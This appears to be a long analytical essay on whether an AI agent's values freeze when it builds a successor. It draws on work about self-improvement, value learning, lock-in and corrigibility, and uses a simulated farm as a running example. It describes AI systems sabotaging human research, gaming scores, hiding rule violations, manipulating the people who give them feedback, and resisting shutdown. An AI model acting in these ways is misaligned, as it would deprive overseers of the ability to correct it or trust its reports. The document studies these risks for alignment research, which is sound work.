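None of these experiments tests whether the moment an agent learns to trust its successor fixes what later versions value, because no agent in them has to decide that a successor is trustworthy before handing over. Han and colleagues' experiments involve no successor, and in Cloud and colleagues' experiments the researchers decide when to train the student. Brown and Young's maze agents kept some of their early goals, but they could not choose a successor either.

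A direct test would vary only that date. Pu and colleagues recommend a similar design, paired continuations, for comparing improvement procedures. Two copies of a system start from the same state, with the same tasks and budget, and differ only in the procedure they use.

Suppose researchers build a simulated farm on which an agent learns what the owners want from 12 weeks of messages. The early messages are only about harvests and costs. From week 6, the owners also complain about harm to the stream. The agent can build a successor only once it has a tool for checking whether a proposed successor will pursue the goal the agent specifies. Some copies of the agent receive the tool in week 3 and others in week 9. Every successor reads all the remaining messages and can build further successors, up to a fifth generation.

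Researchers would also have half of the agent's copies treat their current understanding of the owners as their goal, and the other half treat it as a best guess about what the owners want.

In week 12, researchers would measure the final generation's values by its choices. They could offer it a series of plans that protect the stream at a rising cost to the harvest, and find the largest loss it accepts. Dividing this by the loss that the owners would accept gives a weight w for the stream:

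$$w = \frac{\text{largest harvest loss the successor accepts}}{\text{largest harvest loss the owners would accept}}$$

If the owners would give up 10 tonnes and the successor only 1, then w is 0.1. If the claim is right, we should see a pattern like the one below, which uses invented numbers.

| How the first agent treats its understanding | w with the tool in week 3 | w with the tool in week 9 |
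|---|---|---|
| As its goal | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| As a best guess about the owners' wishes | 0.9 | 0.9 |

If w were the same for both dates in the top row, the claim would be false for these agents. They might have waited before using the tool, or their successors might have kept learning despite their design. A large difference in the bottom row would also be surprising, because it would mean that even agents built to keep learning had lost that ability in the handover.

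Researchers could replace some agents in week 3 without giving them the tool, to separate the effect of trust from that of replacement. They could also ask each final successor what the owners want. A successor that correctly describes the owners' concern for the stream but still ignores it has frozen values, whereas one that answers incorrectly may just have learned badly.

The earlier experiments suggest further precautions. Saebo and colleagues' results imply that values from a model's original training could hide the effect. A language model may already care about fish, so an arbitrary preference, such as for blue crates over green ones, would be a cleaner test. Researchers would also have to record which memories each successor inherits, because memories can preserve an old pattern of behavior. If the parent writes training data for its successors, some of them should instead learn from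 data with the same content written by an unrelated model, because the parent's text may pass on traits unnoticed.

Even a clear result would have limited reach, because the checking tool would give the agent a solution to its reflection problem, whereas the original argument concerns an agent that finds one itself. Researchers would also have chosen which agents treat their current understanding as a goal, so the experiment could show whether the date matters for such agents, but not how often ordinary training produces them.

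## Whether an agent would wait, and whether early values would last

An agent that can build a successor in week 3 could instead wait until week 9. If it kept learning from its owners in the meantime, it would have better values to pass on. So the claim that early values become frozen depends on whether the agent would build its successor early, and on whether anything later would undo that choice.

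### Why an agent might fear its successor

Salib (2024), a law professor, argues in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* that AI systems are much less likely to improve themselves than people think. Most accounts of AI risk assume that a system able to improve itself would do so as soon as it could, because greater ability helps with almost any goal. But humans usually fear a more capable AI system because it may have different goals and will be better at pursuing them, and Salib points out that a less capable AI system has the same reasons to fear it.

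An AI system could copy its own objective function, the rule that scored it during training, but this wouldn't necessarily give it an advantage over people here. Suppose the rule gives a system credit only for the paperclips it makes itself. A successor with the same rule would get credit only for its own paperclips, so the two systems would compete for metal.

Training both systems with the same rule doesn't solve the problem either, because a system may not value what its training rewarded. Salib imagines a system that was rewarded for making paperclips by bending metal and came to value bending. Its successor learns that casting is more efficient and comes to value casting instead. The successor makes more paperclips, but the first system considers it a failure. To pass on the value it places on bending, the first system would have to find that goal among billions of weights, and Salib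 says nobody knows how to do this.

Commenters on a shorter version of the paper objected that many improvements carry little of this risk, such as running on faster chips, adding a calculator or making temporary copies that delete themselves after a task. The reply was that such changes are also less likely to transform a system's abilities. Another commenter suggested that a system could change itself gradually and restore a backup if its goals began to shift. That works only if the system notices the shift in time, since a system with new goals would have no reason to restore the old ones.

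### Which ability comes first

Salib says the outcome depends on the order in which AI systems gain three abilities: improving themselves, recognizing the risk in doing so, and aligning an improved system, which means making it pursue the goals they intend. He gives each of the six possible orders an initial danger level for humanity.

| Order of abilities | What the system does | Initial danger |
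|---|---|---|
| Improve, recognize risk, align | Improves, then pauses until it can align | Moderate |
| Improve, align, recognize risk | Improves without a pause | High |
| Recognize risk, improve, align | Waits until it can align | Low |
| Recognize risk, align, improve | Waits until it can do both | Low |
| Align, recognize risk, improve | Improves as soon as it can | High |
| Align, improve, recognize risk | Improves as soon as it can | High |

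Salib expects the third order because easier abilities usually come first. To recognize the risk, a system needs to understand only that it has goals and that a more capable system might have others. To improve itself deliberately, it must understand this and also do advanced machine learning research. Alignment looks hardest, since there seem to be far more ways to build a capable system than one that is both capable and aligned. Most people can follow the argument for AI risk, but few can advance machine learning and none has solved alignment. He therefore predicts that progress will level off at roughly human ability, "at least if AIs have their way".

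He is not very worried about scenarios in which alignment comes before self-improvement. They would be likely only if alignment were the easier problem, and in that case people, who can already improve AI, would probably solve it soon. This argument is less reassuring about the values a successor inherits, because people might learn how to give a system any goal they liked long before they knew which goal to give it.

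### What the agent is waiting for

Salib's cautious system waits to create a successor until it can make that successor share its goals, but nothing in his argument makes it wait until those goals are good.

A calculation with invented numbers shows what such a system weighs. The farm system brings in a harvest worth 0.6 each season. A successor with the same goal would bring in 0.9, and one with a different goal 0.1. The system counts each season at 90% of the one before, so a steady harvest of x is worth 10x in total. If it builds a successor now, there is a 70% chance that the successor will share its goal:

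$$10\,(0.7 \times 0.9 + 0.3 \times 0.1) = 6.6$$

Suppose one more season of research would raise that chance to 95%. Waiting is then worth

$$0.6 + 9\,(0.95 \times 0.9 + 0.05 \times 0.1) = 8.34$$

so the system waits. But the owners might replace it during that season with a new model that doesn't share its goal. If the probability of this is r, waiting is worth only

$$8.34 - 6.84\,r$$

and once r is above about 0.25, the system does better to build its successor immediately. Salib notes that developers tend to stop running old models when they have better ones. He treats this as a reason for AI systems to obstruct their developers' research, but it could equally lead a system to hurry.

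This calculation doesn't include the trout. During the extra season the system might learn how much the owners care about them, but only if it keeps learning what to value. If it already treats harvests as its goal, it has a reason to use the season to stop that learning.

### If the developers don't wait

The system's preference may not matter, because its developers can carry out the improvement themselves. A commenter argued that once AI systems can improve AI, their developers will have them do it, and that this has already begun. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) also describes frontier models as contributing to the development of their successors. These models do the work their developers assign, so their help is poor evidence of what a system would choose if it were free to refuse.

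Salib accepts that people might push AI beyond human ability directly. He suggests that a few capable systems could agree to prevent it. They might show each other their code to prove their intentions, then sabotage human research by corrupting data or adding bugs. Commenters doubted that the agreement would be stable, and it would have to stop every developer who kept trying.

A system that solves alignment may align its successors only with its own goals. If those goals are bad for people, its successors will pursue them more effectively. Salib agrees, and describes the pause he predicts as a race in which people would have "a fighting chance" to solve alignment first.

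### How soon AI systems might solve alignment

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) provides some evidence about the speed of that race. In the study, agents running on Claude Opus 4.8, an Anthropic model, looked for ways to retrain small models with known faults. The ten faults included deception, power seeking and sycophancy (giving in to a user's stated belief instead of keeping to the truth). For each fault, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, proposed a method, trained the small model for about half an hour, received a score and tried again.

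On each test, the score was the share of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result that the method closed:

$$\text{share closed} = \frac{\text{new score} - \text{old score}}{1 - \text{old score}}$$

A model that rose from 0.4 to 0.85 would have closed 75% of its gap. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of three to five such scores, which is zero if any score is zero, so a method had to improve the model on every test to succeed. Chen and colleagues also rejected methods that noticeably damaged the model's general abilities or copied behavior from a stronger model.

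The agents made progress on all ten failures, closing 26% to 96% of the gap, according to Anthropic. Their best methods also improved results on a test they had never seen, and worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety each had up to eight hours to develop an idea. Their 30 proposals covered seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human proposal on all seven, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to get ahead. On deception, the agents closed an average of 85% of the gap across several runs. Six human proposals averaged 20%, though the best came much closer to the agents' result.

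This comparison favors the agents. The researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas, whereas the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts, some of which would have scored well by luck. Chen and colleagues do not treat the comparison as direct. They also found cheating in 2.4% of the agents' 1,601 recorded runs and excluded those runs. Some agents resubmitted an unchanged method hoping for a luckier score, and others hid that they had broken a rule.

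In another part of the study, closer to succession, Claude Sonnet 5 spent 60 hours looking for ways to retrain an early version of Opus 4.8, a stronger model. Its best method used about 2,400 training examples and closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. The measurements covered only the same ten failures.

In every case, people had already decided which behavior was wrong and how to measure it. Anthropic acknowledges that some failures may be too rare or too new to have a test, and that nobody checked whether the improvements would survive extensive further training on other tasks. Correcting measured behavior is also easier than what Salib has in mind, which is finding a system's real goal in its weights and giving that goal to another system.

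The results suggest that AI systems could become good at instilling specified behavior well before anyone has specified the right behavior. If the farm's owners had tests for harvests and costs but none for whether the trout survive, an automated researcher could build a successor that passed every test but killed the trout.

### What the successor inherits

If the farm system learns in March how to align a successor, before it has heard about the trout, and treats its understanding at the time as its goal, the successor will inherit values fixed at that point.

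If a solution came in September, the system could pass on what it had learned over the summer, and the owners would have had longer to notice and correct its mistakes. But the delay would achieve little if the system had stopped learning in April, or had learned to hide the dead fish from the owners.

If nobody solves alignment and succession happens anyway, the new system's values will come from its own training, whatever its predecessor wanted. The predecessor's values at time t are then not frozen, because they were never reliably passed on. The new system's values depend instead on what the developers understood when they chose the training data and tests, which may be no better than what the old system understood at time t.

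### How values could last for millions of years

Once an agent has successfully passed on its values, they might last a very long time. In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023) argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human, would make it feasible for an institution to pursue almost any set of values for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions. They do not claim that such stability is likely.

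They begin with the storage of information. Written rules leave later readers to guess what the authors would have thought about new cases. With AGI, an institution could store an entire mind that understood its values and ask that mind about each new case. Computers can also protect stored information from corruption by keeping several copies and following the majority. If each copy of a digit has an independent chance ε of being wrong, the chance that most of three copies are wrong is

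$$3\varepsilon^2 - 2\varepsilon^3$$

When ε is 1%, this is about 1 in 3,400. With five copies it is about 1 in 100,000, and it falls exponentially as the number of copies grows. One fire could destroy every copy in a building, so the institution would spread them around the world.

A perfectly stored mind could still change its values as it learned. For difficult decisions, Finnveden and colleagues suggest restarting the original mind and telling it only what it needs to know. The institution could inform several copies in different ways and have them discuss the answer. Less-informed copies could also examine better-informed ones and report any whose conclusions they would reject. If an argument kept changing the minds that heard it, the institution could keep other copies from hearing it, or even halt progress in philosophy.

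Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge that those methods would prevent endorsed changes in values as well as drift. If the farm system's successors used them, the system's original mind from March would decide whether the successors' later concern for the trout was a malfunction.

Finally, the institution would have to survive. Finnveden and colleagues cite an estimate that natural disasters have about a 1 in 10,000 chance per century of destroying humanity or permanently ending its civilization. At that rate, humanity would have about a 37% chance of surviving natural disasters for a million years. They expect an AI civilization to do much better, since it could store energy to outlast the dust from an asteroid impact and keep spare copies of everything. To protect itself from human and AI opponents, the institution would use loyal AI systems for all its essential work and watch anyone who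 might build dangerous weapons or a rival power.

This assumes that the institution begins with uncontested economic and military dominance, perhaps because most of the world's powers agreed to establish it, and that someone can align AI systems at roughly human level. Finnveden and colleagues think this is easier than the usual alignment problem, because a dominant institution could use slow and expensive methods without falling behind rivals. They are confident about storage and about the institution's survival once it is dominant, but less certain that it could align its systems and prevent every kind of drift. If an otherwise stable arrangement did end, they think alien civilizations would be the most likely cause.

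Finnveden and colleagues also doubt that lock-in needs a single decisive moment. An institution might first make itself stable for a few decades, then for centuries, and settle its values gradually as it became more confident in them. This would give it time to correct early mistakes, which an agent that fixes its values when it builds its first successor would not have. Gradual lock-in is therefore possible even if trusting a successor does not freeze an agent's values.

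### Whether competition would keep changing values

The need for dominance is the most open to dispute. Without a dominant power, values that help their holders gain resources could spread at the expense of others. According to the *Transcript of Beren Millidge’s Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop* (2025), human values are products of competition rather than arbitrary preferences. If that competition continues among AI systems, their initial values may not last.

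The usual reply is that a patient agent can compete without changing what it wants. If ruthless expansion wins, an agent that wants large wheat harvests can expand ruthlessly now and farm later. Its values would then not affect how well it competed.

But this strategy requires the agent's successors to keep its values through a long series of changes. The agent must therefore check each new design before using it, whereas an agent that doesn't care which successors hold power can skip the checks and expand sooner. One writer who makes this argument sees a more than 30% chance that competition will go on shaping values indefinitely. The writer also points out that today's most powerful societies are not those that work hardest to stop their members' values from changing.

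Even a small cost could matter eventually. Suppose careful agents begin with 90% of all resources and grow by 5% a year, while careless ones begin with 10% and grow by 6%. The careless agents catch up after

$$\frac{\ln 9}{\ln(1.06/1.05)} \approx 232 \text{ years}$$

If checking successors slows the careful agents' growth by only 0.1 percentage points, this takes about 2,300 years, still short compared with a million. If successors can share their makers' values exactly without slowing growth, the careless agents never catch up.

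So this part of the dispute depends on whether exact copying will become easy. It may for a system that keeps an explicit utility function separate from its knowledge. It looks harder for a trained network whose goals are mixed up with its skills, particularly if each successor has a new design. Finnveden and colleagues add that a dominant group could stop its rivals before they caught up, and that competition from new inventions would end once there was nothing important left to invent. The calculation also assumes that both groups can keep growing at constant rates, which they couldn't do if resources ran short.

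Competition would weaken the claim that an agent's values at time t last forever, but it would not correct those values, because it favors whatever values help their holders spread. After enough rounds of competition, the farm system's successors might stop caring about harvests and still not care about trout.

### Handing over to systems that revise their values

If values will otherwise freeze or drift, people might try to have them change for good reasons. Bentham's Bulldog defends this approach in a guest post for Forethought, a research organization. He wants people eventually to hand most high-stakes decisions to AI systems that keep reflecting on what matters. He compares keeping today's values forever to the ancient Egyptians imposing theirs on every later society, and argues that competition would shape values if people left them alone. He also expects such systems to be more virtuous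 and intelligent than people, and fast enough for a period of very rapid change.

Before the handover, he would require people to have strong evidence that the systems have no hidden motives. The systems should also have made good decisions where less was at stake, such as in running a company. He suggests requiring systems from several developers to agree on any plan, to reduce the risk that one company or government would use the handover to seize power.

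The proposal's main difficulty is that people would have to judge the systems' moral reasoning before relying on it. Bentham's Bulldog suggests surveying professional philosophers and designing tests of philosophical skill. Once the systems had done well, people could ask them whether their conclusions were objectively true. But he admits that ethical answers are harder to verify than those in many other fields. A system whose reflection had gone wrong might pass the same tests and be just as sure of its conclusions. People would choose a standard for good reflection using their understanding at the time, much as the farm system does when it chooses a successor in March.

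He replies that human control is risky too, since people have kept harmful institutions going for very long periods. If the handover comes early, he would also like a legal process for people to take back control. But he says a complete handover would eventually give AI systems control of the legal system. After that, people could take back control only if the AI systems still allowed it.

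## Successors that go on learning what to value

A parent that passes on a process for learning values, instead of finished values, gives its successor a chance to correct the parent's mistakes. In the farm calculation, the learner did best when the parent wanted whatever the owners wanted. That result assumes the owners' answer didn't depend on how the system asked. A system that already wants something may have reasons to influence the answer, and a good design for a learning successor has to remove those reasons.

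### A probability for every candidate

Armstrong describes an agent with a set of candidate utility functions. Let C(u) be the statement that u is the correct one. The agent chooses the action

$$a^* = \arg\max_a \sum_w P(w \mid e, a) \sum_u P\big(C(u) \mid w\big)\, u(w)$$

Here e is the evidence so far, and w is a complete way the world might turn out, including everything people tell the agent. The first probability is an ordinary forecast. The second comes from a rule that connects events in the world with correct values. For example, the rule might make V2, a healthy stream, certain to be correct in any world where the owners say they want one.

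This rule determines what counts as evidence about values. A soil test changes only the farm system's forecasts, but a complaint can also change its values if the designers included complaints in the rule. Armstrong uses "moral fact" to mean any fact that the agent's programmers have made relevant to its morality, and he doesn't assume that there are moral truths for the agent to discover.

### How an agent can steer what it learns

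An agent must begin with some values, because without them it would have no motive to do anything, including learn. Armstrong uses the term motivated value selection for cases where an agent's existing values lead it to manipulate the process that gives it new ones. It might choose which people to ask, wait until they are tired, or ask leading questions. In extreme cases it might threaten people, or take over the channel that carries their answers and send itself the answers instead.

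In his main example, taken from a comedy sketch, an agent is unsure whether to bake people cakes or kill them, and it gives each value a probability of 0.5. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths, and each cake or death is worth one point if the corresponding value is correct. The agent can also ask people first, and it will fully accept their answer. If it doesn't ask, it will cause three deaths, because 0.5 × 3 is greater than 0.5 × 1.

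A badly designed agent judges its later actions by its present, evenly divided values:

$$\text{ask: } 0.5\,(0.5 \times 1) + 0.5\,(0.5 \times 3) = 1 \qquad \text{don't ask: } 0.5 \times 3 = 1.5$$

The agent therefore doesn't ask. The parent that took its mixture of guesses as its goal refused to build a learner for the same reason. Armstrong's formula avoids this mistake by scoring each outcome by the values that are correct in that world. Asking is then worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2, so the agent asks.

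But if the agent has already worked out that people will answer "cake", asking will certainly lead to one cake, worth 1 point. Not asking leaves its values evenly divided and is still worth 1.5, so the agent avoids asking. If it could instead bake three cakes or cause only one death, asking would be worth 3, and the agent would give up almost 1.5 points to ask.

### The condition that removes the motive

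Rational beliefs about facts don't allow this kind of evasion. Someone who is certain that tomorrow's forecast will convince them it is going to rain should already expect rain. More generally, an agent's present credence should equal the average of the credences it expects to have later. Armstrong applies the same condition to values. For every utility function u and every action a,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[P(C(u)) \mid a\big] = P(C(u))$$

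He calls this conservation of expected ethics. The agent that knows people will say "cake" violates it, because its expected credence in cake is 1 if it asks and 0.5 if it doesn't. To satisfy the condition, it would have to value only cake already, and then it would gain nothing by staying silent. The condition still allows the agent to learn. If it considers both answers equally likely, asking can move its credence from 0.5 to 0 or 1, because the average remains 0.5.

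This condition turns out to be too weak. Suppose the agent can make three of one thing but only one of the other, and will find out which is easier before it acts. It expects 1.5 points, since it will choose the easy option. Now a reliable source is about to say that the correct value is the harder one to satisfy. Once the agent hears this, it will have to choose the hard option, worth 1 point, so it would rather not listen. Yet cake and death are still equally likely to be correct, so the condition holds. Armstrong therefore requires it to hold given any fact h:

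$$\mathbb{E}\big[P(C(u) \mid h, a)\big] = P(C(u) \mid h)$$

He says it isn't clear how to design such an agent, or whether the stronger condition is too strict to be useful.

Human feedback makes the condition especially hard to meet. Suppose the farm system accepts whatever the owners say. If it asks on the day they sell the harvest, there is a 90% chance that they will say they care most about harvests. If it asks beside the stream in August, the chance is 40%. The system can score 100 if its goal is harvests but only 60 if its goal is the stream, which is harder to look after. Asking on market day is worth

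$$0.9 \times 100 + 0.1 \times 60 = 96$$

and asking in August is worth 76, so the system asks on market day.

According to the forum post *Reward function learning*, anything that depends on human feedback generally has this weakness, because the agent's actions affect the feedback. In the comments, its author adds that when an AI system asks people what they want, both the system and the people learn about those preferences, and the people also form new ones. He thinks they need to form new preferences because their existing ones are so contradictory and incomplete. But this also lets the system manipulate them, and he knows of no clear line between manipulating people and helping them decide.

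A commenter suggested keeping learning and acting separate. The part of the system that learns values would not predict how its questions might change people, so it couldn't choose questions for that purpose. It would ask whatever it expected to be most informative, and the system would act on its best guess in the meantime. This would prevent deliberate steering, but a question could still change what the owners want. Asking "how much harvest would you give up for the trout?" might create a preference that the system then recorded as one the owners already had.

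Armstrong's paper also describes a design that avoids the condition by dropping the probabilities. The agent pursues u until it receives a signal to pursue v. Its score then includes a correction for whatever it expects to gain or lose by the change:

$$U_{\text{new}} = v - \mathbb{E}(v \mid \text{change}) + \mathbb{E}(u \mid \text{no change})$$

If the farm system expects 80 points from its old goal and 50 from its new one, the correction adds 30, so it expects 80 either way. It therefore has no reason to block or provoke the signal, but it also has no reason to keep the mechanism that lets it learn. Armstrong acknowledges that such an agent might build other agents without that mechanism, in which case the learning would end with the first generation.

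### Learning that the agent can't influence

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes two standards for a learning process. Its example is a child who will become a banker or a doctor and accepts the advice of whichever parent it asks. The reward function for banking gives a reward of 10, and the one for medicine gives 1.

A learning process is uninfluenceable if the agent only discovers facts about its environment that its own actions can't change. Let μ be the environment, including what each parent would say, and let h be everything the agent has done and observed. The probability of a reward function R is then

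$$P(R \mid h) = \sum_\mu P(R \mid \mu)\,P(\mu \mid h)$$

A process is unriggable if the average reward function the agent expects to end up with is the same whatever policy π it follows. In other words, the following sum does not depend on π:

$$\sum_h P(h \mid \pi) \sum_R P(R \mid h)\,R$$

Every uninfluenceable learning process is unriggable, but an unriggable one may still be influenceable. Which standard the child's learning process meets depends on what the child believes about its parents.

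| What the child believes | Unriggable? | Uninfluenceable? |
|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, and either answer is equally likely | Yes | Yes |
| Each parent is equally likely to give either answer, regardless of the other | Yes | No |
| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | No | No |

In the last case the child can choose its own reward function by choosing whom to ask. Suppose the child loses 1 point under both reward functions if it asks the mother. It still asks her, because 10 − 1 is more than the 1 it would get as a doctor. It gives up a point for an answer it already knew, and would have done better by either reward function if it had asked the father. Armstrong and colleagues proved that an agent with an unriggable process never makes a choice like this, which is certain to do worse by every reward function it might learn.

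An unriggable process can still go badly wrong. Suppose a coin flip decides whether an agent plays chess as white or black, and the agent normally gets a point if its own side wins. Before the flip, it can reverse the rule and get the point if its opponent wins instead. Either way, it has a one-half chance of ending up wanting white to win, so the process is unriggable. But the agent reverses the rule because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

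Armstrong and colleagues propose making any learning process uninfluenceable by basing it on what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. If people tell an agent to pursue whatever goal they write in an envelope an hour from now, the agent can forge the note. Forgery will not help if they instead tell it to pursue the goal they would have written had they never switched it on.

In a simulation that tested this, the agent walks across a small grid to ask a parent, then collects money or a stethoscope. It loses 0.1 points with each step. The correct career is defined as whatever the mother would say. The ordinary agent accepts the first answer it gets, whereas the counterfactual agent pursues what it would have learned by going straight to the mother.

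| Parents' answers | Ordinary agent's expected score | Ordinary agent's true score | Counterfactual agent's true score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All combinations equally likely | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |

In the first case, the ordinary agent walks to the mother to hear an answer it could have predicted. In the second, it avoids both parents and takes the money, because one answer would commit it to medicine. In the third, it asks the father because he is nearer.

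On the farm, the counterfactual method might remove some of the learning along with the manipulation. The system would pursue what the owners would have said in August if it had been switched off since March. But then it wouldn't have killed any trout, so the owners might never have thought about them.

An uninfluenceable process can also lead an agent to learn the wrong values. *Reward function learning* describes a household robot that can ask an adult or an infant what to do. The rules "ask the adult", "ask the infant" and "find out what the adult wants and do the opposite" are equally uninfluenceable, and so is a process that never learns anything.

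Armstrong and colleagues add that if people can modify a learning process while it is running, it will almost certainly be riggable. Meeting their standard therefore means settling a great deal in advance, including what counts as "asking" and who counts as a "parent". A parent agent building a successor would have to settle these questions at time t. Protecting the learning process more firmly from interference also makes any mistake in it harder to correct later.

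### What a learning successor can't learn

The owners' wish for wetland was one value missing from the list of hypotheses. Such an omission matters even if the owners never express the value, because it also affects which questions the successor thinks are worth asking.

Suppose the system's hypotheses all have the form

$$s \times \text{stream} + (1-s) \times \text{harvest}$$

where s can be 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9. Clearing an old orchard would add 10 to the harvest score without affecting the stream. The owners' grandmother planted the orchard, and they would never agree to clear it. But clearing it gains between 1 and 9 points under every hypothesis, so no answer about s could change the decision. The system therefore sees no value in asking and clears the orchard. It may be very unsure about s, but that uncertainty does nothing to protect the trees.

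*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) raises a similar objection to giving AI systems a short list of moral principles. Human psychology contains hundreds of drives. Even if programmers transferred rough versions of ten of them, the system would disregard the rest, and might protect people from harm at the cost of their liberty.

The rule for interpreting evidence also stays fixed. Before they had the system, the owners bought a cheap, toxic spray every year. They may plan well and not care about trout, or they may care but never have read the label. The forum post *reward learning summary* models a person as a reward function R and a planner p that turns R into behavior. Many pairs of p and R produce the same behavior, so once the system can predict everything a person will do, watching them provides no further evidence about R. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the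 preferences of irrational agents*, Mindermann and Armstrong likewise conclude that observation can't settle the preferences of an agent whose degree of rationality is unknown.

The designers therefore have to assume something about how people make mistakes. They could let the successor learn this too, perhaps by asking the owners which purchases they regret, but it would then need a rule for when to believe their answers.

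Someone also has to choose the people the successor consults. In the grid experiment, the mother was right only because the experimenters had defined the correct career as whatever she would say. An agent that faithfully followed the father could not discover its mistake by asking him more questions.

### What people would want if they knew more

The farm system might try to avoid depending on what the owners want at any particular time by asking what they would want if they knew more and had thought longer. Yudkowsky illustrates the idea with Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A when the diamond is in box B. Someone who knew this wouldn't help Fred much by giving him box A, because he would have asked for box B if he had known where the diamond was.

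Yudkowsky applies this to everyone. He defines humanity's coherent extrapolated volition as "our wish if we knew more, thought faster", and were more like the people we wish to be. The system would predict how people's wishes would develop, including through contact with one another, and act where those wishes agreed. Strong wishes would count for more than weak or confused ones. The system would need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. Where the predictions diverged, it would keep people's options open.

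Let D be the idealizing procedure and xₜ the information about the owners at time t. The hope is that

$$D(x_{\text{March}}) = D(x_{\text{August}})$$

In March the owners haven't thought about the trout, but if a capable system can predict that they would object once they knew what the spray does, it can protect the trout before any of the fish die. If all starting points led to the same values, it wouldn't matter when the parent built its successor.

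Learning the same arguments in a different order may lead to different values. In the comments on *What is ambitious value learning?*, a forum post about inferring a complete utility function from human behavior, one participant thought his values would be different if he had read Yudkowsky before the philosopher Peter Singer rather than after. Another suggested starting from the person as they are now and predicting how they would respond to new experiences, but conceded that some people would find that starting point arbitrary. The first participant still hoped that the order of arguments would rarely make something he now considers very important seem worthless.

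A deeper objection is that the designers have to choose D at a particular time. They must decide how long the imagined owners think, which facts the owners learn, and which of the owners' traits count as errors. If the designers make these choices in March, they rely on the understanding they have then.

Yudkowsky's response is to treat the first procedure as provisional. He calls it the initial dynamic, and its main job is to find out which procedure people would want in its place. Each procedure selects the next, until one selects itself:

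$$D_{n+1} = D_n(\text{“Which procedure should come next?”})$$

This would let the system correct many early mistakes, but it could settle on any of several procedures. Suppose one procedure consults only the couple who own the farm, and after long thought they still want it to consult only them. Another also consults the neighbors downstream, and the whole group wants to keep it that way. Each group would keep the procedure it was consulted under, so the designers' initial choice determines whether the neighbors are ever consulted.

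Yudkowsky concedes that different starting points may lead to different self-consistent results. He writes, "The decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision." He would accept any of several results as long as people could live well under it. He also recognizes that a majority might vote to exclude everyone else from the procedure, and he sees no way to rule this out in advance without the programmers imposing their own values.

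He does try to avoid first steps that people couldn't reverse. For example, he prefers to begin with a collective procedure because people could use it to choose a separate procedure for each individual. If they began with separate procedures, nobody could change the rules that connect them, and the programmers' mistakes in those rules would be permanent.

A designer's view of the right procedure can change quickly. Yudkowsky's essay first included rules for how much agreement the system would need before it acted. Two days later, he decided that most of these rules might not belong in the initial dynamic, because they could make it too hard for people to replace the procedure with a better one. A system launched during those two days would have included the rules.

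In one proposal from the discussion of ambitious value learning, the system first learns how people want to live while they are still working out their values, perhaps in a safe place with time to think and talk. It then learns their values only from lives of that kind. Another participant replied that this assumes people aren't mistaken about how they want their lives to go. The proposer agreed that he himself is almost certainly mistaken about this. The other participant thought the result might still be close enough to the right values to produce a very good future.

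That defense is reasonable where the early mistakes come from ignorance. The owners failed to think about the trout, for example, and almost any procedure that gave them more information would correct that. The defense is weaker where the procedure itself leaves someone out, because the couple may think for longer and still never give the neighbors a say.

Yudkowsky also considers appointing a "Last Judge", who would see the predicted outcome before anyone started the system and could only approve or reject that outcome. But the judge would also have the values of the time. Yudkowsky imagines showing Americans of 1800 their country in 2000. He suggests that even most abolitionists would have been disgusted by interracial marriage, and that some might have questioned whether ending slavery was a good idea if it led to such marriages.

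## Successors that accept correction

If a successor learns its values by a faulty procedure, more learning won't repair the procedure, so someone else has to be able to change it. A corrigible agent is willing to let the people responsible for it correct it, alter it or shut it down. Even if the farm system's values in spring were wrong, its owners could still replace them in August, provided every successor had inherited that willingness.

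### What a correctable agent would do

An agent that judges every change by its present goals normally has a reason to resist correction. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, looked for an agent without that reason and set four conditions:

1. It tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off.
2. It doesn't deceive or manipulate them.
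3. It repairs safety measures that break, or at least reports the damage.
4. It preserves their ability to correct it when it modifies itself or builds new systems, so it builds only agents that are also corrigible.

An agent that is uncertain about its values may still resist correction. Soares and colleagues imagine an agent built to maximize people's inner satisfaction, whose programmers plan to correct it by telling it when they are unhappy. The agent would be willing to learn whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more, but it would resist anyone who tried to switch it off to stop it from drugging people, because its programmers made their mistake in how they told it to work out what is right.

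Penalties for deceiving people or blocking an off switch are also unsatisfactory, because an agent that still gained by misleading its programmers would look for ways to do so that the penalty's definition missed. Soares and colleagues would rather build an agent that has no reason to look for such loopholes.

### Making the agent indifferent

"Corrigibility" studies a simple version of the problem, in which an agent has a shutdown button. The agent acts, its programmers press the button or leave it alone, and the agent acts again. One utility function, U_N, covers normal work, and another, U_S, rewards shutting down. The task is to combine them so that the agent obeys the button, has no motive to prevent or cause a press, builds only successors that also obey, and otherwise maximizes U_N.

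Simply switching from one function to the other doesn't work. Suppose the farm system expects a harvest worth 80. If shutting down is worth 20, it has a reason to hide the dead trout so that the owners won't press the button. If shutting down is worth 120, it has a reason to kill trout so that the owners will press it.

Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, starts from a similar difficulty. A guard who sits with a finger on a detonator may only give a clever AI system a reason to take control of the detonator or the guard. His alternative is to make the system indifferent. Soares and colleagues' version adds a correction f, which depends on the agent's first action a₁:

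$$U = \begin{cases} U_N & \text{if nobody presses the button} \\ U_S + f(a_1) & \text{if somebody does} \end{cases}$$

$$f(a_1) = \mathbb{E}[U_N \mid \text{no press}, a_1] - \mathbb{E}[U_S \mid \text{press}, a_1]$$

Like Armstrong's correction for a change of goals, f gives a press and no press equal value to the agent, so it won't give up any of U_N to change the chance of a press. After a press, the agent can no longer affect f, so it does best by shutting down.

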